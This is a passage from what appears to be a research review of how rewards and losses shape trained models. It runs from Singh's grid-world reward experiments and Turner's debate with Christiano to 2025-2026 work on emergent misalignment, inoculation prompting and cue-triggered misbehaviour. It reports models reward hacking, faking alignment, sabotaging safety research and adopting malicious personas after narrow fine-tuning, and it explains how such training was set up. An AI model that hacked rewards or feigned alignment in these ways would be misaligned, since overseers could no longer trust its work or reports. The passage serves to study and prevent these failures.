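In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a six-by-six grid with barriers, food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps hunger away for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The locations of food and water differ between environments but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

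Many of these rewards led to higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-based one had a penalty of this kind, but the penalty had to be the right size. If the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, the agent spent its time near the water and ate less.

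The agent's learning method would eventually find the best policy for whatever reward it has, so the thirst penalty helps because the agent's lifetime is finite. Presumably the penalty lets the agent learn that water is useful before it learns that drinking makes eating possible. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) also reports rewards that improve learning more than the task's natural reward, this time found by an automatic search over programs.

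*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) links the benefit to the agent's limitations. The agent is a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The paper compares a reward for eating with one that adds a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently in the same place.

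In one version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped a lot at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird moves at random, or at depth 8 and above, where it can always plan as far as the worm. In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on it:

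| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Planner rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Planner with the best mixed reward | 74.5 |
| Planner that also tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The best mixed reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With the designer's own goal as its reward, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than an agent that moved at random.

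These results support the claim that a reward needn't look like the goal, but they only partly support Turner's account. Sorg's bird is a program that plans to maximise whatever reward it receives, so the reward is its goal. Turner says this usually isn't true in deep learning. The results also cover performance only in the environments where the agents learned. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of an unusual reward disappears for unbounded agents, which can maximise the designer's reward directly. If so, these experiments give less reason to choose an unusual reward as agents become more capable.

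### A classifier that learns more from the wrong loss

More recent evidence comes from neural networks that classify images. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often build this preference into the loss. If a missed case is 99 times as bad, they multiply the loss on pneumonia images by 99. *Misaligned by Design*, an economics working paper that has not been through peer review, compares this with another method. The network trains on the ordinary loss, and engineers apply the costs to its predictions afterwards. If it gives pneumonia a probability of q, they replace q with

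$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

For example, a probability of 5 per cent becomes 84 per cent. The paper tests both methods on chest X-rays and on everyday images from the CIFAR datasets, with five training runs for each. It scores the results on the weighted loss, which should favour the network trained on that loss.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
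|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Infiltration (another X-ray finding) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than training on the weighted loss in all seven of the paper's comparisons, and in six of them its worst run beat the other method's best. The two methods differed less in how useful the predictions were for making decisions. Usefulness rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but was the same to three decimal places in two other cases. Training on the weighted loss still beat training on the ordinary loss without any adjustment.

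The paper's explanation is that a classifier has two tasks, learning how probable each class is and choosing an output given those probabilities. The weights provide the right incentive for choosing an output but can weaken the incentive to learn the probabilities. With weights of 99 to 1, the best output is 0.96 for an image that has a 20 per cent chance of showing pneumonia and 0.997 for one with an 80 per cent chance, so telling these images apart reduces the loss only slightly.

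This explanation is less certain than the measurements. Only 0.3 per cent of the training X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, so most of the probabilities should be very low. The weighted output changes quickly in that range, going from 0.23 to 0.75 as the probability rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent. According to the paper itself, the weights can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities.

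Even so, the designers' preferences were completely explicit, and the loss that expressed them was worse to train with. On the production reading, the ordinary loss was better aligned, if we count the later adjustment as part of the setup. However, the experiment concerns accuracy on familiar kinds of images, and the paper doesn't claim that its classifiers have goals.

### The argument from human values

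Turner's most ambitious argument is about people. The human brain produces reward signals, for example in response to sugar, and these affect what a person learns. Yet people don't seem to act to maximise the signals or the things that trigger them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is trying to save his friends, not to activate part of his reward system. Turner thinks that past rewards shaped the soldier's values without becoming what he values, and that the same is true of people who care about their family or protect dogs.

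In the older vocabulary, human values are inner alignment failures with respect to the brain's reward circuits. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope conclude that trying to prevent such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values. Pope would instead study which failures produce which values, and then try to bring about one that produces good values.

Turner compares AI training to how one person learns over a lifetime, because both involve many small updates to a network that learns from rewards and predictions. He thinks the more familiar analogy, in which evolution selected for reproductive success and got people who want other things, is loose.

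He treats the argument as weak evidence. He compares the hypothesis that inner alignment is a good way to get human-compatible values into an AI with the hypothesis that inner alignment failures are a good way to do so. The human case is more probable under the second hypothesis, and he guesses that the factor is about two, or one bit of evidence. Someone who gave the second hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent and the first 90 per cent should then raise the second to about 18 per cent.

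Even a factor of two may be too much. Any process that produced human beings would be the only known source of human values, so the fact that this one did is weaker evidence than it sounds. Turner says the process has run billions of times, but almost all of those runs used nearly the same brain design, so they provide little evidence about what would happen with a different one.

The human case also lacks a designer who specified the values beforehand, and we approve of human values because they are ours. Turner says we can ignore why evolution found the reward circuits it did and look only at what they produce. That is fair if the question is whether rewards turn into goals, but AI developers want to know whether they can choose a reward that leads to the values they specified. Singh and colleagues found their thirst penalty by trying thousands of rewards on complete lifetimes, and they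 suggest that evolution did something similar for animals. Developers of powerful AI can't count on so many attempts.

It is also hard to say exactly what people fail to maximise. Singh and colleagues distinguish primary rewards, which are built in, from secondary rewards, which an animal learns because they predict primary ones. Turner grew fond of geese after he and his girlfriend played a video game about a goose, and he infers that he now finds thinking about geese rewarding. He admits that such learned rewards complicate the question, because what people value becomes strongly correlated with what they find rewarding. The soldier may not be maximising primary reward, but it is less clear that he is acting against everything his reward system has learned.

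Turner quotes a magazine's summary of a medical case from 1986, in which doctors implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a region deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button that triggered it, ignoring her family and hygiene, until she had an open sore on her finger. Turner takes this as evidence that human reward circuits would be a terrible thing to optimise. But the case also suggests that people with ordinary values may start pursuing something close to reward once they have a direct way to get it.

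### Can anyone predict what the updates will do?

Christiano agrees that it is worth thinking about how updates shape a model, but he says most of the substance is in how one does it. He thinks the approach has to lead to better predictions than the alternative, or at least useful additional ones, and that it should work for existing language models if it is going to work for future systems.

He also defends asking whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss. If it would, gradient descent should eventually correct the behaviour, unless the optimisation fails or the stakes are too high to wait for that correction. If training selects a policy for low loss in a broad range of situations, there is also some reason to expect low loss in other situations.

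Christiano describes a method for predicting GPT-3's behaviour that he thinks many people already use. They assume that the model has certain knowledge and reasoning abilities, then ask what the best next-word prediction would be on the training distribution, given those abilities. To predict how GPT-3 will continue half a recipe, for instance, they would ask how such recipes usually continue on the internet. He says the method is far from perfect but generally works well, and that many of its apparent errors go away once people think more carefully about the training data. He thinks it would be an extremely strong entry in a competition for short pieces of advice on predicting GPT-3.

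Turner quotes Pope's observation that GPT-3 doesn't "want" to predict well, since a user can easily prompt it to pick out hard examples for its own future training, which would lead to more prediction errors. Christiano's method can still account for this behaviour, because when a text shows someone choosing hard examples, the likely continuation is another hard example. A model's behaviour can therefore be easy to predict from its training loss even if low loss is not its goal.

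We can't use Christiano's method to predict which of the two-feature agents will go to gold outside the corner, because they all had the same loss in training. The update formula gives exact answers, 62, 97 and 99 per cent, but only because we knew the features and the starting weights. Nobody can list these for a large language model. Turner doesn't expect a precise theory to arrive in time, but he thinks rough analysis of the updates can already produce insights. In 2022 he said he would become more pessimistic if within about a year he had no experimentally verified insights that depended on the chisel view. Later training experiments on language models bear directly on whether the same rewards can generalise differently.

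Another reader accepted everything Turner said about chisels but drew the opposite conclusion. If a loss doesn't directly determine what a model will pursue, designers have even less control than they thought, and the model may end up with bizarre values that are very hard to predict from the training recipe. This seems right about control, but Turner's reply is about what designers need to achieve. He argues they no longer need a score that is safe for a superintelligence to maximise, and he thinks it is enough for an AI to care about people in a meaningful way among its other values. Whether that makes the whole problem easier depends on how predictable the updates are.

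Another difficulty with the production reading is that it can't be applied before training. Hubinger had rejected a similar definition because he wanted to assess a loss independently of the network. In the example, the same reward would count as fairly well aligned when used to train one network and badly misaligned when used to train another. The designers could find this out only by training the agent and then testing it or looking inside it. Until then, they have only the rationale. Turner thinks that supervising a system and examining its internal workings are easier in the early and middle stages of training, although still quite hard.

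### Should people stop calling losses aligned?

Turner wants people to say how they would like a model to think and act, and why they expect training with a certain loss to produce that, instead of calling the loss aligned. He has also suggested replacing the term "outer alignment failure" with a statement that the reward function rewarded bad behaviour in situations A, B and C. "Inner alignment failure" would become a statement that training reinforced undesired cognition when the system did something superficially good.

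One reader largely agreed with Turner but wanted to keep some vague words. He said he found a word like "alignment" helpful because he didn't know what it means for an algorithm to achieve a goal such as writing good novels. In his view, the word refers to a large, confusing problem and keeps people from forgetting the part they haven't clarified. Turner accepted words that mark confusion, as long as people add that they may have formulated the problem wrongly. He objected to "outer" and "inner" because they imply that somebody has already divided the problem correctly.

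In another exchange, Turner asked what it would mean for a reward to capture what someone really wants. A reader offered the example of noughts and crosses, with a reward of 1 when X has won, −1 when O has won and 0 at all other times. The reader wants X to win in as few turns as possible. Turner replied that even this reward isn't outer aligned on Hubinger's definition, since a model could do equally well by tampering with the score. He doubted that the definition identifies a real problem, because nobody has trouble training a program to play the game. The reader asked what kind of thing a desire is, if it can't be compared with a reward function. Turner said he didn't know, but that a desire isn't the same kind of thing as a loss.

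The word "captures" makes it easy to miss a flaw in the reader's example. X can win as early as its third move, but winning on its fifth earns the same reward of 1. If future rewards count in full, X therefore has no reason to win quickly. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, the quick win is worth 0.81 at the start of the game and the slow one about 0.66, so the reward favours the quick win, as the reader wants. The reward function is the same in both cases, and only the discount factor, which is part of the training setup, differs.

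## Can the same rewards produce models that generalise differently?

The two-feature agents earned the same rewards but generalised differently because they started out differently. A large language model has learned far more before it receives any reward, including, from text, how helpful assistants, careless programmers and villains tend to write. Since 2025, researchers have trained such models on the same answers or the same reward while varying the instructions or the models' earlier training, then measured how the models behave in other situations.

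Most of this work uses fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict answers it is given, with cross-entropy as the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward. Many experiments vary the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message.

### Honest answers that led to more cheating

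Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designers didn't want. Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tried to produce a reward-hacking model by training it only on answers that don't hack. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with some tests, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

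They first collected answers from GPT-4o-mini, using a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It hacked 28 per cent of the time. They then removed every hack, using a language model as a judge and checking by hand, which left 146 honest answers. Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers without the system prompt. They call this recontextualisation, because the model trains on each answer as if it were a reply to a different prompt.

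The trained model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the encouraging prompt instead stayed in place during training, the model hacked less than before.

The likely reason is that each answer contained written reasoning as well as a program. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. In the example with three numbers, the reasoning included a possible workaround for the wrong tests, but the program that followed was correct. Training made this kind of reasoning more common even without the prompt, and some of the additional reasoning presumably led to a hack.

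Azarbal and colleagues also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a closely related model's outputs through patterns that seem unrelated to the trait. They tested this by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. But every model hacked more after recontextualised training than after training with the prompt left in, so they concluded that the effect isn't purely subliminal. One reader suggested that a model that already reasons about hacking learns little from the reasoning and more from the honest programs that follow it.

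The feedback reading predicted less hacking, if good feedback means rewarding good final programs. So did the optimum reading, since a model with the lowest possible cross-entropy on this data would answer as the examples do, and no example contains a hack. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so this case differs from CoinRun, where two goals fitted the training levels equally well. The model hadn't reached the optimum, and training had moved it towards more hacking on the way. The labels were perfect if they were meant to grade only the final program, but someone who also graded the reasoning would have marked down many of the answers.

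Turner had suggested that perfect labels might still cause bad generalisation, and he counts the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations leading up to it. He admits that his prediction was less precise than the final experiment. One reader replied that people had worried about models doing the right thing for the wrong reasons long before Turner's essays. Another pointed out that the experiment supports a weaker claim, that training on written reasoning makes the model write such reasoning more often, which is close to what the loss directly trains it to do. Turner's view also requires that training strengthen the hidden computations that originally produced the words. That needs further support, because the gradient strengthens whatever would make those words more probable, whether or not it originally produced them.

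The researchers confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They didn't train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the reasoning. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In the perfect-labels experiment, the change appeared on the task the model had trained on. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had found changes that went far beyond the training task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment (described in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

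Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned to give secure code in reply to the same requests. The other learned to give the same insecure code, but to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control matters more here because the loss rewarded the same answers and only the requests differed.

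*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar dataset in which the answers exploit a stated grading method. In one example, a user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says that more terms are better, and the assistant pads the list by defining many concepts twice under different names. Such padding is not evil, but Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, list this dataset among those that cause broad misalignment. They also produced broad misalignment by training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A control dataset of popular preferences had no such effect.

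Under the feedback reading, the insecure code is bad feedback, so we should expect a worse programmer, but we have no reason to expect one that praises Nazis. The answers about recorder music need no correction under this reading, because an odd taste isn't a mistake. The optimum reading predicts less, since it doesn't constrain answers outside the training distribution. The production reading concerns what the training did to the model as a whole, which is the right question, but it doesn't predict these answers by itself either.

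### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two teams published a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers train the model on the flawed answers but add an instruction that asks for the flaw, then remove the instruction when they use the model. The perfect-labels experiment did the reverse, generating answers with a prompt that encouraged hacking and then training the model on them with a prompt that did not.

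To demonstrate this, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then replied to other questions in capitalised Spanish. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never spoke Spanish without the instruction, though it still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. In another dataset, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably spoke French.

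They then applied the method to insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment when the models were tested without it. The models still wrote insecure code, hacked rewards or expressed unpopular tastes, so they had learned the narrow behaviour without most of its wider effects.

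In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of flawed data. For the first, they trained Qwen 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on programs that passed a visible test but didn't solve the problem. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct solutions and hacked less. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. They suggest that it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked programs.

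In the second setting, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from data where every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. In the test reviews, mentions of ambience went with low scores. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. One of the other two settings was a mathematics task where the user was always right in training, which taught the model to agree with users. The other used toxic replies from an internet forum. Inoculation helped in both, but the wording could matter a great deal. In the mathematics task, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

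A later paper, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, is more critical of the mathematics result. A model that stops agreeing with a false claim hasn't necessarily learned to correct it. The paper finds that inoculation rarely produces genuine correction on a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts.

Wichers and colleagues present the method as changing the instructions to fit what the training rewards, rather than changing the rewards to fit the task. On the feedback reading, this turns bad feedback into good feedback, because a program that passes only one test is the right answer to someone who asks for that. The feedback reading therefore predicted these results. It explains Tan's data about tastes less well, because telling the model that it is evil worked there too, even though a fondness for recorder solos isn't the correct response to that instruction.

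### The same method in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers choose the bad answers. It is more worrying when a model finds a hack by itself during training on ordinary tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught models about hacks by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents, then trained them in coding environments that Anthropic uses to build its products. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report that the models that learned to hack went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When a system prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but this no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

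According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, preventing the hacking also worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, as did varied safety training based on human feedback. But Dubiński and colleagues report that one of MacDiarmid's models still misbehaved in some contexts after training on human feedback.

Jose and Stastny repeated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They trained it for only 24 steps on 103 programming problems, after making the tests wrong and leaving ways to pass them without solving the problem. They scored misbehaviour by averaging ten measures, most of them from conversations in which another language model probed the trained model and judged the result. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to hack, and only in runs where they did. With an inoculation prompt stating that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in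 this case, the models learned to hack but scored about the same as models that hadn't.

The program that computed the reward was the same with and without the prompt. On the optimum reading, it was misaligned in both cases, since a policy that hacks gets the maximum reward. This reading correctly predicts that the models would hack, but not that only one group would misbehave elsewhere. The feedback reading can distinguish the groups only if the prompt makes hacking good behaviour. That is doubtful, because the designers permitted hacking during training but never wanted programs that don't work.

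Other attempts to replicate Anthropic's findings have given less clear results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used publicly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to hack consistently, but rates of misalignment were low on every test except one, in which the model can frame a colleague for its own benefit. Contrary to Anthropic's result, average misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked for hacking, though one of the researchers acknowledged that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much about inoculation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* describes another case where hacking didn't spread into the worst behaviour. So a reward that favours hacking doesn't always produce a model that is bad in other ways,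 and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

Inoculation prompts can also be more general in reinforcement learning. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that Wichers and colleagues had to describe the expected hack quite specifically, while Anthropic's general prompts worked. Designers can write a specific description only if they know how the model will hack. One plausible reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers with the prompt in place, so it learns from hacks that the prompt made likely. In supervised fine-tuning the answers come from elsewhere, and a vague prompt may not make them more likely.

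### Does training select a persona?

A popular explanation for emergent misalignment is that language models learn many personas during their early training on text, and fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. Insecure code given without warning is more typical of a malicious or careless assistant than of a helpful one. A model that shifts towards such a persona will also answer questions about politics or medicine as that persona would.

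This can be written as a piece of probability theory. Suppose that the model behaves like a mixture of a helpful persona and a malicious one. Let L be how many times more likely the malicious persona is to give a certain kind of training answer. After n such answers, an ideal learner's odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times L^n$$

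If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and L is 2, ten answers bring them to about even. If the user asked for the insecure code for a class, both personas would supply it, so L is close to 1 and the odds hardly move. This calculation shows how identical answers could have different effects under different prompts, although gradient descent doesn't carry it out and real models don't contain just two personas.

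A member of Wichers's project explained inoculation this way in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work. At the start of the project, the commenter had thought that inoculation made the reinforced behaviour obedient, but they later came to think that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training answers, so training would not strengthen a "reward hacking persona". This would be an L of 1 or less in the formula. A malicious assistant would probably do something worse than quietly insert errors into code, so the training answers are mild for a model that has been told it is evil.

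Tan and colleagues think something similar happens with the data on unpopular tastes. They think the model associates the answers with malice, although the answers aren't malicious, and the prompt accounts for that malice in advance. Jose and Stastny also cite some evidence from Wang and colleagues (2025), who found features in a model's internal representations that correspond to misaligned personas and control the effect.

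The persona explanation fits the production reading well, because it concerns the kind of model that training produces. It also supplies part of what that reading leaves unspecified, the inductive bias that comes from earlier training on text. But it is easy to apply after the fact. If training on recorder solos had produced an unusually kind model, someone could probably have found a persona to explain that too. Researchers can test the explanation by predicting which prompts or documents will change the result.

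### The prompt is part of the data

All the inoculation results have a less interesting possible explanation, which is that the model learned the bad behaviour only for inputs that contain the instruction. A model's input x includes its prompt, so adding an instruction to every training example changes the training distribution, and testing without the instruction takes the model out of that distribution. If this explanation is right, any fixed sentence should have some effect, even an unrelated one about planets.

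A small model shows how this explanation and the one from Tan and colleagues could both be partly right. They propose that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so that training has less reason to change the model in general. Suppose that the logit for answering in Spanish is

$$z = g + p\,x$$

where g is the model's general tendency, x is 1 if the training prompt is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the effect of the prompt. The general tendency starts at −5, which means Spanish in 0.7 per cent of answers. Training on Spanish answers continues until z is 5. When the prompt is present, each gradient step changes g and p equally.

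| Training prompt | Starting p | Final g | Final p | Spanish without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0 | 99.3% |
| A sentence about planets | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| An instruction to speak Spanish | 8 | −4 | 9 | 1.8% |

The irrelevant sentence halves the amount of Spanish at test time only because the model ties half of what it learns to that sentence. The instruction reduces Spanish much more because the model already speaks it 95 per cent of the time when given the instruction, which leaves little to learn. An instruction about Spanish is irrelevant to capital letters, so it should likewise make the model learn capitals less well. Tan and colleagues saw this in GPT-4.1, but not in a smaller Qwen model.

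In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for these effects in seven setups based on the two original papers. They trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a statement about Venus or a description of a perfume designer. These prompts significantly suppressed some traits in most setups but had the opposite effect in the Spanish experiment. In the insecure-code setup, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, as did training with one neutral system prompt and testing with a different one.

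They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with up to thousands of rephrased versions, so that the model couldn't attach what it learned to one string. This often brought back the traits they wanted to keep, but in most setups it also brought back much of the bad behaviour. In the insecure-code setup, it removed the benefit of inoculation entirely.

Another problem is that a prompt may already make the model give almost exactly the training answers. The loss can then hardly fall, so the model learns very little, good or bad. Riché and Warncke think this may explain some apparent successes with prompts that describe the training task in full. In their insecure-code setup, such a prompt worked, while a prompt about general malice didn't.

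They used smaller models than GPT-4.1 and only one training run for each result, and their attempt to repeat the programming experiment was inconclusive. They don't think the original findings are wrong. They think that when inoculation works well, it mainly affects the unwanted trait, but that part of its measured effect comes from the change in distribution. They can't tell how much. Someone who had worked on recontextualisation reported similar effects from irrelevant prompts in a couple of settings.

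Several results are hard to explain by the change in distribution alone. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but left out the statement that the model's code often had subtle errors, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Their inoculated models also kept writing insecure code without the prompt, so not everything they had learned depended on it. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from around 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three models of 6.9 billion parameters. Relevant prompts protected better than placebos, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was present at test time. If the bad behaviour had merely become dependent on the prompt, it should have returned in full.

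The explanation based on surprise also has a gap. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more bad behaviour before training usually protected better during it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, using the Qwen 2 base model, none of the instructions drew out any hacking before training, yet the instructions still protected the model. It hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, but it may have learned to early in training, and the prompt would then have started to have an effect partway through.

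These experiments show that designers can change how a model generalises without changing any answer or score, so someone who inspects only the scores would miss the change. They don't show the same loss and dataset producing two different models, because an inoculation prompt changes the training distribution. This objection applies less to the perfect-labels experiment, where the model was trained without the hacking prompt and still hacked more when tested without it.

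### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Ordinary tests may miss behaviour that a model has learned only for certain inputs. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such behaviour in models that no longer seemed misaligned. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

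They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer in a programming format, the rate was 25 per cent. With the same prompt, it was 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the data was insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. The model then gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the programming-format prompt, but this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

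The control model trained to write insecure code for classes was also more misaligned than it had seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and wrapped the standard questions in a similar request for teaching materials, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

Even a weak cue could trigger the trained behaviour in inoculated models. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers when given system prompts to be honest and direct. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model. The small model above could behave similarly if another system prompt resembled the training prompt enough to give x a value of 0.5. The inoculated model would then speak Spanish 62 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent before training.

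Dubiński and colleagues also tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against the data about Hitler's harmless preferences by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. With no system prompt at test time, models trained without the instruction identified as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, while adding it suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs. But when the instruction was present at test time, the models identified as Hitler in nearly all their answers. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, so the researchers treat these results as examples of what can happen, not as a rule.

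Training on answers closer to the model's own weakened the triggers for misalignment. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. The exact training prompt later triggered misalignment in 11.6 per cent of answers when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, against 21.6 per cent when another model had. With the self-written answers, similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so it may leave weaker triggers than most of these experiments did, but these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

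The feedback reading gives little reason to expect any of this, since it leaves out which features of a training situation a model will treat as important. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". If so, a judgement about whether a model has the intended cognition must also specify the prompts it applies to.

### The same training from a different starting point

The best way to show that the scores don't determine how a model generalises is to keep the prompts and answers fixed and change only the model's state before training. Tan and colleagues did this in a small experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first taught it to reply in capitals when its system prompt said it was Alice, and in Spanish when the prompt said it was Bob. They then trained it on data with both traits, using inoculation prompts that relied on these associations. The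 prompts worked only if the model had already learned what the names meant. This fits the idea that a prompt works by drawing out the trait. The presence of a fixed string doesn't easily explain the result, because the string is there whether or not the model has learned the associations.

Jose and Stastny tried to use the same principle for safety, by testing whether developers could inoculate a model before training without changing the training prompts. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. By every test they used, the model accepted this view. It spoke well of hacking, defended the view in debate, and judged its own hacked answers more favourably.

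They then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The models that had been given the documents learned to hack faster and ended up more misaligned than models that hadn't. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, all four runs would have scored above the other five by chance about once in 126 times. The documents had already raised misbehaviour on one of the tests before any reinforcement learning, but the difference remained without that test.

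A simple version of the persona explanation predicts that the documents should have helped, because a model that has learned that hacking is acceptable should be less likely to associate it with malice. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents instead strengthened an existing link between hacking and misalignment. They had more success with documents that linked hacking to particular ethical positions, which earlier training had given the model no reason to associate with it. Models trained on these documents expressed those positions after learning to hack. So developers may be able to add a new association more easily than they can remove an old one, at least with this amount of data. What a model said about hacking also poorly predicted how learning to hack would change it.

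Training the same model with the same loss function, training answers and inoculation prompt can lead to different results. Dubiński and colleagues repeated their inoculation against the Hitler persona, changing only the random seed, which controls chance features of a training run. When they later told the models to be funny while roleplaying, some never identified as Hitler and others did so in up to 90 per cent of answers. We would judge these models differently only under the production reading.

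## Does a trained model come to pursue its own loss or reward?

Many of the models in these experiments learned to exploit their tests. Saying that they wanted the reward is a claim about their internal cognition, and it can mean several things. If it were literally true of a model, we could predict what the model would do in a new situation from what would earn the most reward there.

### Four agents in the coin maze

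One agent might want the stored number to be good, which in the coin maze means a high reward in the computer's memory. Another might want its predictions to match the labels. This makes most sense for a predictor, such as a network that watches the mazes and forecasts whether the computer will record a button press. A third agent might want to be the policy that training selects, so that later versions of the network keep acting as it does. A fourth might want the gold coins that the reward describes.

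While the button works and nobody can fool the person behind the glass, the three agents in the maze all run to the gold coin, and the predictor forecasts a press. They come apart in other situations:

| What the agent wants | The button jams | The person can be fooled | Training has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
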